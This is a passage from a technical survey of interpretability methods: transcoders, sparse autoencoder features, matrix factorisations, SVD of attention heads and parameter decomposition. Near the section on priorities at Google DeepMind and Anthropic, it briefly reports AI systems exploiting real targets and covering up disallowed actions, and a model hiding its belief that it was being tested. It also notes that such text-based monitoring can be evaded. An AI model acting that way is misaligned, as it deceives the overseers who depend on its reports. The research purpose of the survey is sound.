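‖MLP(x) − b − Σ_i f_i(x) d_i‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x).

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction that determines what it reads from the residual stream and a decoder direction that determines what it writes back. A researcher can replace the MLP block with the transcoder and follow the computation from feature to feature. This adds a second possible source of error, since the transcoder may produce the right output through a different computation from the original block's.

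Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), let a feature write to many layers. A feature in layer k reads the stream there and has a separate decoder direction for layer k and for every layer after it. The imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output is

b^(ℓ) + Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} Σ_i f_i^(k) d_i^(k→ℓ).

When several successive layers strengthen the same concept, separate transcoders need a feature for it in each layer, and these near-copies clutter any diagram of the computation. A cross-layer transcoder can represent them all with one feature. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to graph how Claude gets from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

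Neither kind of transcoder replaces attention. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, trained further transcoders for the queries, keys and values of GPT-2's heads.

### From a direction to a label

Training a dictionary produces unlabelled directions, called features. Bricken and colleagues labelled theirs by studying what activates each feature, what it adds to the model's output and what happens when they change it. One feature from their 4,096-feature dictionary illustrates this method.

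They first looked at text on which the feature was active and guessed that it detected Arabic script. To test the guess, they scored every token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Arabic's share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature misses some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-" in five sampled cases. A second Arabic feature was active on exactly those tokens.

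They then multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the MLP's output weights and the unembedding matrix, as one would for a neuron's output vector. The tokens whose logits rose most were Arabic characters and fragments of them. The SAE's training doesn't use these later weights, so the match between the tokens the feature promotes and the text that activates it is independent evidence that the network uses the feature.

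Finally, they subtracted the feature from the activations, which made Arabic tokens less likely in Arabic text. They also pinned the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model produced text that matched the feature's label. Pinning a feature is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activations or holding them at a set value.

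In the two-neuron example, removing f_A on input A changes the activations to (0, 0) and y to 0. Adding it when no concept is present gives (1, 1) and y = 1, as expected from the label "A". But adding it on input B gives (2, 1) and y = 3, a value that no single concept produces. If B and C occur together, f_A is active while f_B and f_C are inactive, so the label "A" is wrong about the input even though it correctly describes what the network computes from it.

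A feature's weights also connect it to the original units. If the SAE reconstructs neuron activations, each entry of d_i is the coefficient of one neuron. For f_A both coefficients are 0.71. For the Arabic feature, 27 neurons have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. Because neurons differ in scale, Bricken and colleagues found it more reliable to look for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's than to compare coefficients. For the Arabic feature, that neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages in which Arabic is only a small part, so anyone studying only neurons would have missed the feature.

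An SAE can take the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer as its input. Each decoder vector has one block per head, and the norm of each block shows how much that head contributes to the feature. When a feature g reads the residual stream instead, an earlier neuron u contributes n_u (w_out,u · e_g) to its input, and an earlier feature f contributes its own activation times (d_f · e_g).

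In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call fixed products such as d_f · e_g virtual weights. A large virtual weight doesn't prove that g depends on f, because all features share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, and two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. Showing that one feature depends on another therefore requires evidence from real inputs as well as from the weights.

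### The blind rating of features and neurons

Hand-picked examples cannot show that features are generally easier to interpret than neurons, so Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate both without knowing which was which. They divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them, because a polysemantic neuron can appear to have a single meaning when people see only its strongest examples. The annotator formed a hypothesis about the unit and scored each interval against it. The score reflected confidence in the explanation, how well the activations and output weights fitted it, and how specific it was.

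The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12 out of 14, and Bricken and colleagues regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

They also ran larger automated tests. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then predicted the unit's activations on new text from the explanation alone. Its predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanation to judge whether the unit promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

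The gap is too large to dismiss, but the rating has limits. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors. The comparison left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which never or almost never fired. Output weights are also easier to interpret in a one-layer model, where the MLP block feeds directly into the logits. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the choice of comparison, arguing that this small model's neurons were hard to interpret but those of modern language models mostly are not. If that is right, the rating shows that an SAE helped with one model, but not how much a larger model needs one.

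### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary of clear features may still omit much of what the network does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This raised the loss 21% as much as zero-ablating the MLP block would have, so they report that the features recover 79% of the block's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

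Such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because zero ablation does so much damage. Suppose that zero-ablating a layer raises the loss from 2 to 7, and replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises it from 2 to 2.25. The SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. But if lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2 takes ten times the training compute, the model with the SAE performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer of the residual stream usually did at least this much damage, and sometimes made the model perform like one trained with less than a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit may require SAEs at several layers, which could degrade the model further.

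The researcher Leo Gao broadly agreed, and added that SAEs should also be judged by how well people can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda also agreed, but pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find, which makes the conversion into compute uncertain. He reports the rise in loss directly.

When researchers study one feature, they can avoid most of this damage by subtracting only f_i d_i from the real activation. This leaves everything else in place, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model behaves normally apart from the change under study. But the unreconstructed part still has no label, and it may contain features that matter to the behaviour.

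Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are the right ones. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary made of the two neurons reconstructs every activation perfectly but has no feature for A. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

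### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

The features that dictionary learning finds depend on the dictionary's size, though they should not depend on it much if they are the network's real units. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in their 512-feature dictionary, three in the one with 4,096 features, and many more in the one with 16,384. They call this feature splitting.

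The three base64 features track real distinctions. One fires mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature gives less weight to another digit as the next token, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Similarly, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose splits into versions for machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation, each with its own predictions ("the classifier", "the subgroup", "the Lagrangian").

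Features merge as well as split as a dictionary grows, so a small dictionary is not simply a coarser version of a large one. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network has an idealised set of very specific features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If that were the whole explanation, the size of the dictionary would only set the level of detail, and features would only split, like the branches of a tree.

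Absorption is more damaging, because it makes a label false in particular cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature may appear to detect words that begin with a certain letter but not activate on a few of them, because more specific features activate instead.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let p be a direction for "begins with S" and q a perpendicular direction for what is specific to the word "short", both of length 1. The activation for "short" is p + q. Representing it with one feature for p and one for q incurs a penalty of 2, while a single feature along p + q incurs a penalty of √2. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "begins with S" feature fires on every S word except "short".

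The same reduction in the penalty gave A its own feature in the two-neuron example, revealing a concept that no neuron represents alone. Here it splits a concept that the network represents with one direction. The penalty cannot distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the activations, not on how later layers use them.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, so its general features cannot stay inactive on inputs that only specific features in the larger dictionaries cover. This design somewhat reduces reconstruction accuracy.

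Features can change even when the dictionary size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

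Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They trained two transformers from different random seeds and an SAE on each, then matched every feature in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic feature correlated with its match at 0.91. This test is more lenient because several features can share the same best match, and the dictionaries were far smaller.

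Features that activate on the same text can also have different effects on the output. Two features that detect an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated across the vocabulary. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation. Their weights differ on thousands of tokens that are implausible in that position, and those differences probably have no effect.

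Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. If so, a feature found in only one run can still have a correct label and a real effect, and researchers cannot infer that the network lacks a concept just because one dictionary has no feature for it.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Dictionary learning might be worthwhile despite these faults if its features were more useful than the alternatives, but *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that classifiers built from SAE features did worse on average than linear probes in each of several difficult conditions. A linear probe, the usual alternative for detecting a concept, is a classifier such as logistic regression that learns one direction in the raw activations from labelled examples. The simpler methods could also provide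 many of the insights into the data that had seemed to be an advantage of SAEs.

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested concept detection and steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and found that SAEs were not competitive at either task. Prompting was the best way to steer the models, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods took the average activation on text with the concept and subtracted the average on text without it.

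These tests favour supervised methods in one respect, because someone has already named the concept and collected examples of it. An SAE needs no labels and can find distinctions that nobody thought to look for, like the one between kinds of base64. Poor steering results may be partly due to the choice of feature. A feature that activates on a concept need not have much influence on the output, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* allows that future SAEs may prove useful, but treats this as a separate question from whether current ones already are.

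### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts that differed in kind from the training data. The linear probes did better and needed little compute. The test should have favoured SAEs, since a feature that captures the general concept ought to transfer better than a probe fitted to particular examples. In 2025 the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work. Attempts to use SAEs for other tasks, such as making a model forget information, had also given disappointing results, and problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated.

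That December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with measurable tasks to check progress. It recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only when those fail. Researchers can still use an SAE under this rule, but they have to show that it has an advantage over a probe.

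Anthropic, where much of the work on SAEs began, changed course a year later for different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's main reasons concern the models more than the method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

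Some newer tools use an autoencoder without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The output describes the model's state at one moment, so there is no fixed unit to assign a function to. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the activation, and does not directly reward accuracy or readability. Even so, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. Lindsey reports that tools that translate activations into text now underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, though they are not yet reliable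 enough to be a primary line of defence.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new SAE design from the company's fellows programme. The SAE works with activations averaged over a whole conversation turn.

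## What do matrix factorisations of activations and weights reveal?

A matrix factorisation writes a table of numbers as a product of simpler tables. An SAE does roughly this to activations, but it also trains an encoder and uses a sparsity penalty to choose among the many products that would fit. Older methods need no encoder and choose by other rules, such as keeping the pieces at right angles or forbidding negative numbers. Researchers have factorised activations recorded on many inputs, the weights of a single head or MLP block, and most recently all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model at once. Factorising activations finds patterns that occur in the data, while factorising one weight matrix finds directions that a component can read or write, whether or not any input uses them.

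### How the constraint shapes the units

Let X be a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each recorded input. A factorisation with k factors has the form

X ≈ ZY.

Each of the k columns of Z is a proposed unit, a pattern of activity across the neurons. Each column of Y gives the units' coefficients for one input. Many different sets of units fit the equation equally well, because (ZR)(R⁻¹Y) equals ZY for any invertible matrix R. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) presents several common methods as this factorisation under different constraints. In the two-neuron example, X has the columns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the inputs A, B and C. With k = 2, five methods give the following results.

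| Method | Constraint | Units found | Coefficients on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | Units at right angles | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 and 0 |
| Principal component analysis | The same, after subtracting the average | (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 0.47 |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative number in Z or Y | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | No negative number in Y | Many pairs, such as (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 1 and 1 |
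| k-means | One unit per input, with coefficient 1 | (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), or the mirror image | 1 for one unit only |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of terms σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. The u_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v_i, and the singular values σ_i run from largest to smallest. The first k terms give the closest rank-k approximation, measured by squared error. In the example the singular values are √3 and 1. The component along the first direction, (1, 1)/√2, determines y, because y depends only on h1 + h2. Keeping only this direction moves both B and C to (0.5, 0.5), and y is still correct on all three inputs. But this direction is not specific to A, since its coefficient is 1.41 on A and 0.71 on each of B and C. The second direction, (1, −1)/√2, contrasts B with C, a difference that does not affect y.

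The match with y depends on how often each concept occurs. If B were twice as common as A or C, the first direction would tilt to (0.85, 0.53), even if the network stayed the same. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation before applying SVD, which reverses the order of the two directions here. The contrast between B and C comes first and accounts for 75% of the variance, and A has a coefficient of 0 on it.

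Non-negative factorisation lets units add but never cancel. Building (1, 0) from non-negative patterns therefore requires at least one pattern that involves h1 alone, and (0, 1) likewise requires one that involves h2 alone. The two factors are thus the neurons themselves, and A appears as B's pattern plus C's. With k = 3, k-means gives A its own unit. Non-negative factorisation could also include the pattern (1, 1), but its constraint doesn't favour that pattern over the other two together, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty does.

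Four of the five methods reproduce the activations exactly, so researchers can't choose between them by how well they fit. If a researcher reports that the network represents "B minus C", or that it represents A as a combination of B and C, that result is partly due to the constraint the method imposes.

### Semi-non-negative factorisation of MLP activations

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied non-negative factorisation to the activations of a chess-playing network, to look for structure without first choosing concepts to test for, and displayed the factors as patterns over the board. The method suits language models less well, because their activations, such as those of SwiGLU neurons, can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that preprocessing to remove the negative values may distort the structure of the activation space. Semi-non-negative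 factorisation allows negative numbers in Z but not in Y, so an input can never contain a negative amount of a unit.

This looser constraint leaves many solutions, as the two-neuron example shows, and Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, add a second one. They record the neuron activations of one MLP layer and alternate between two updates, solving for the best Z with Y fixed and then adjusting Y by a multiplicative rule that keeps it non-negative. They also keep only the largest few per cent of the entries in each column of Z and set the rest to zero. Each feature is then a small weighted group of neurons, and it writes

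f_i = Σ_j z_ij w_out,j

to the residual stream, where z_ij is the weight of neuron j in feature i. The matching row of Y shows which tokens contain the feature and how strongly.

This method limits the number of neurons in each feature, whereas an SAE's penalty limits the number of features active on each input. In the two-neuron example, keeping one entry per column turns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) into multiples of the two neurons' directions. It also rules out (1, 1), the direction that gave A its own feature in the SAE.

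Shafran and colleagues tested features from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the detection test, a language model described the inputs on which a feature was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. Their scores were similar to or better than those of public SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLP blocks, and clearly better than those of SAEs with the same number of features and the same small training set.

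The steering test started from the words "I think that" and added each feature, or its negative, at seven strengths. A language model rated the 112 continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and each feature's score was its best result. The factorised features beat the SAE features in every layer tested in Gemma and Llama. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, the supervised method based on average activations that did well at detection in *AxBench*.

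Part of this success comes from the test's design. In later layers, the concept label comes from the tokens that the feature's output vector promotes or suppresses most, so steering with the feature should make the model produce those tokens. This is also true for the SAEs, but the test compares 100 factors with a random sample of 100 features from far larger public dictionaries. A few broad factors may be easier to steer with than a random sample of narrow features. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 factors per layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

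The factors for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Thursday raised the "Thursday" logit by 4.5 and changed those of the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6. Amplifying Tuesday's exclusive neurons mainly suppressed the other days, lowering each by 2.2 to 3.3 while raising "Tuesday" by only 0.5.

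Shafran and colleagues conclude that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect real structure, because the model itself seems to build specific concepts by adding neurons to a general group. This could plausibly explain why a "weekday" feature splits into seven, but it doesn't explain absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on inputs that clearly belong to it.

### Singular vectors of a single weight matrix

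A head's weights are the same whatever text the model reads, so factorising them avoids the dependence on data that moved the first singular vector in the two-neuron example. For a head's OV circuit,

W_O W_V = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

When the head attends to a token with residual vector x, term i adds σ_i (v_i · x) u_i to the residual stream, scaled by the attention weight. The head therefore reads along v_i and writes along u_i with gain σ_i. The number of terms is at most the dimension of the head's internal vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.

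Multiplying u_i by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens that this part of the head promotes, just as it does for a neuron's output vector. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) traces this reading of OV matrices to Millidge and Black (2022). *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) applies it to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that earlier studies had linked to recalling facts. The approach needs no training and can be applied to other matrices. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies SVD to MLP weights as a less compute-intensive alternative to SAEs and cross-layer transcoders, which introduce approximation errors.

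A list of promoted tokens does not show whether any input has a large component along v_i, or how later layers change what the head writes. The directions SVD returns are also not unique. Reversing the signs of u_i and v_i together gives the same matrix, so the tokens at the bottom of the list matter as much as those at the top. If two singular values are equal, their directions can rotate within the plane they span without changing the matrix. For example, a head that doubled every vector in a plane would have no preferred directions there, but an SVD routine would still return two. When singular values are close but not equal, a slight change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle.

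The right-angle rule is a further restriction. In the two-neuron example, the matrix that maps concepts to neurons has the same entries as X. Its two singular directions correspond to 2A + B + C and B − C (up to scale), so neither isolates a single concept. The matrix has rank two, so there can't be a third direction.

### When singular vectors match features

If a network stores concepts in superposition, their directions overlap, and perpendicular singular vectors cannot match all of them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when a match should occur anyway. They studied the QK circuit, for which SVD splits the score between positions i and j (before division by √d) into

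Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

A term is large only if the attending token matches u_k and the attended token matches v_k.

A small model first learned to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed 10 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. An attention head was then added that had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the first token and another was in the second. After training, the head had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two features. Those features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference. The same thing happened with 20 pairs of features at once in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions.

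Franco and colleagues also proved a result for the single-pair case. Let f be the relevant feature of the attending token and F the matrix whose columns are all the features that token can contain. After training, the left singular vector satisfies

u ∝ (FFᵀ)⁻¹ f.

If the features spread evenly in all directions, FFᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and u points exactly along f. Features in a real model don't spread evenly, but the match between u and f weakens only slowly as the spread becomes less even. Their average cosine similarity in the small model was still above 0.75 when the unevenness was close to the highest level estimated for GPT-2.

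Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features and only a few features determine where a head attends, a few singular vectors should account for the attended token's advantage over other tokens. In Pythia-160M heads already known to take part in the names task, one to four singular vectors were usually enough. Rotating the vectors at random, with the singular values unchanged, removed the effect, which shows that the particular directions matter and that a few large singular values can't explain the result. The evidence is still indirect, because a direction that a head uses sparsely need not correspond to a concept that people would recognise.

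The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values. This is possible because each term multiplies a singular value by the projections of the two tokens. A singular value of 2 with projections of 5 and 4 contributes 40, while a singular value of 10 with projections of 1 and 1 contributes 10. Reading just the top few singular vectors of a head can therefore miss what it does. In support of this caution, *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weights of pretrained transformers with random matrices and finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. These findings are hard to reconcile with *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which treats a head as a set of channels that carry information only when all the singular values involved are large enough.

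A researcher can instead select directions by their importance to a task. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked direction takes its value from a corrupted prompt, much as in activation patching.

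| Task | Directions masked | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 77% |
| Completing with a larger number | 95.2% | not applicable | not applicable | 33% |
| Gender of a pronoun | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal, which is fair for pronouns but not for numbers, where the masked model agrees with the full one only a third of the time. The retained directions reproduced the original predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values, consistent with the evidence from Pythia. In one attention head, three directions seem to have different functions, such as marking names or the first token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not establish each direction's causal role, and that training can only choose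 among directions already fixed by SVD. SVD computes these directions from one matrix at a time and does not account for how the rest of the network uses the result.

### Decomposing the attention and MLP weights together

Like SVD, parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into simple pieces, but it chooses them by their effect on the model's final output. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradient attributions to select components that each spanned the entire model, so every component took as much memory as the model itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition used smaller pieces and trained a network to predict which ones are needed for each input, but researchers applied it mainly to toy models and to a single layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to every layer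 of a language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the company Goodfire released in May 2026.

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. As with SVD, the subcomponents add up to the original matrix, but they need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, so VPD can represent concepts in superposition. In the two-neuron example, suppose the aim is to reproduce h1 and h2 with as few pieces as possible on each input.

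| Decomposition of the weights | Pieces in total | Needed on A | Needed on B | Needed on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular directions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One piece per neuron | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One piece per concept | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last decomposition has more pieces than the rank of the matrix, but only one is needed at a time. The piece for A reads A and writes (1, 1), which raises both neurons together. Which pieces are needed also depends on the choice of output. If only y counts, the pieces for B and C are never needed, because y is 0 on those inputs with or without them.

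To find out which pieces an input needs, VPD trains a second network to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay. An importance of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should not change the output. During training VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the multiplier is always 1. If g = 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The second network is a large one. From the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

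Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions when r is random | Unimportant pieces should be removable in typical cases |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same changes when an optimiser picks r to do the most damage | They should also be removable in bad cases |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over subcomponents | Each position should need few pieces |
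| Frequency minimality | The sum of gᵖ·log₂(1 + s), where s is the subcomponent's total of gᵖ over the batch | A piece should not serve unrelated purposes |
| Weight difference | The squared gap between W and the sum of its pieces | The pieces should add up to the real weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of important pieces. VPD also treats the difference between W and the sum of the pieces as one more piece, with its importance always set to 0, so that it can't contain anything the model's output depends on.

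The frequency loss helps separate unrelated mechanisms that the rank-one constraint allows to be combined. If two mechanisms share a reading or writing direction, their sum still has rank one. Splitting them doesn't lower the importance loss, because one half or the other is needed whenever the combined subcomponent was. But the frequency loss grows faster than in proportion to use, so a subcomponent needed half the time adds more to the loss than two each needed a quarter of the time. Even with this loss, some subcomponents still seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along v_c or against it.

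### Why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stays the same. Subcomponents that cancel each other out can pass this test even though each has an effect. In the two-neuron example, suppose that on input B one subcomponent adds 1 to the input of h2 and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only the second sets h2 to 1 and raises y from 0 to 1, which wrongly indicates A. VPD therefore has to count both as important on B.

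A decomposition that explains nothing can also pass the weaker test. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate component for every training input. Each component produces the right output for its own input and counts as unimportant for all the others, and one more component makes up the difference from the real weights. This lookup table reproduces every output perfectly when only the important component is switched on, though it contains nothing of the model's own algorithm. It fails as soon as some of the other components are also switched on.

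The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the first input and another set for the second, their union should work on both, because the subcomponents found in only one set are unimportant on the other input. Without this property, adding the explanation of a second prompt might break the explanation of the first.

For the same reason, VPD should not split features as SAEs do. If training split one mechanism into many specialised copies, the copies marked unimportant would sometimes be switched on too, making the output too large and turning it in the wrong direction. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the extra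 features available to them.

A second test matched units between small and large decompositions by the direction they write. Among the features of the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger ones, against 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This comparison is less convincing because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and when VPD was run twice with different random seeds, the average similarity between a writing direction and its closest counterpart was only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match at all. For per-layer transcoders with their usual training objective, the average similarity between seeds was 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a unit's label describes only one valid way of dividing the weights.

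### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance exceeded one millionth. That is fewer than the 18,432 singular directions these matrices can have. An average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above 0 at each token position.

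Many of VPD's subcomponents respond to recognisable inputs. In the second attention layer, one subcomponent of the key matrix responds to the word "it", and one subcomponent of the value matrix responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most subcomponents of the query and key matrices span several heads, including a pair that carries out much of the layer's attention to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues also gave a language model sets of texts in which all but one activated a given unit, and asked it to pick out the exception. When only importances above 0.1 were counted, the model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features.

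How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones are switched on. Recovered compute measures this as the fraction of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss as the pieces.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
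| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using all the pieces recovers 82.4%, so they nearly add up to the original weights, but this simplifies nothing. The sparse description, with about 205 pieces per position, recovers 11.8%. Bushnaq had estimated a tenth or less for an SAE at a single layer, whereas VPD replaces all 24 matrices at once. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and in how efficiently their developers used the training compute. Still, 205 pieces per position omit much of what even this small model has learned.

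### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP blocks and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units. This held when they adjusted the count for the two matrices in each MLP block, and when they counted active parameters instead of units.

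This lead was partly due to the training objectives. VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained to imitate each layer's output. For a fairer test, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final predictions. In one version, each transcoder received the residual stream as altered by earlier transcoders, and in another it received the unaltered stream from the original model. They tested every version with both kinds of input. The table gives the rise in loss, and its transcoder figures are for per-layer transcoders.

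| Method | Tested on the altered stream | Tested on the clean stream |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on the clean stream | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

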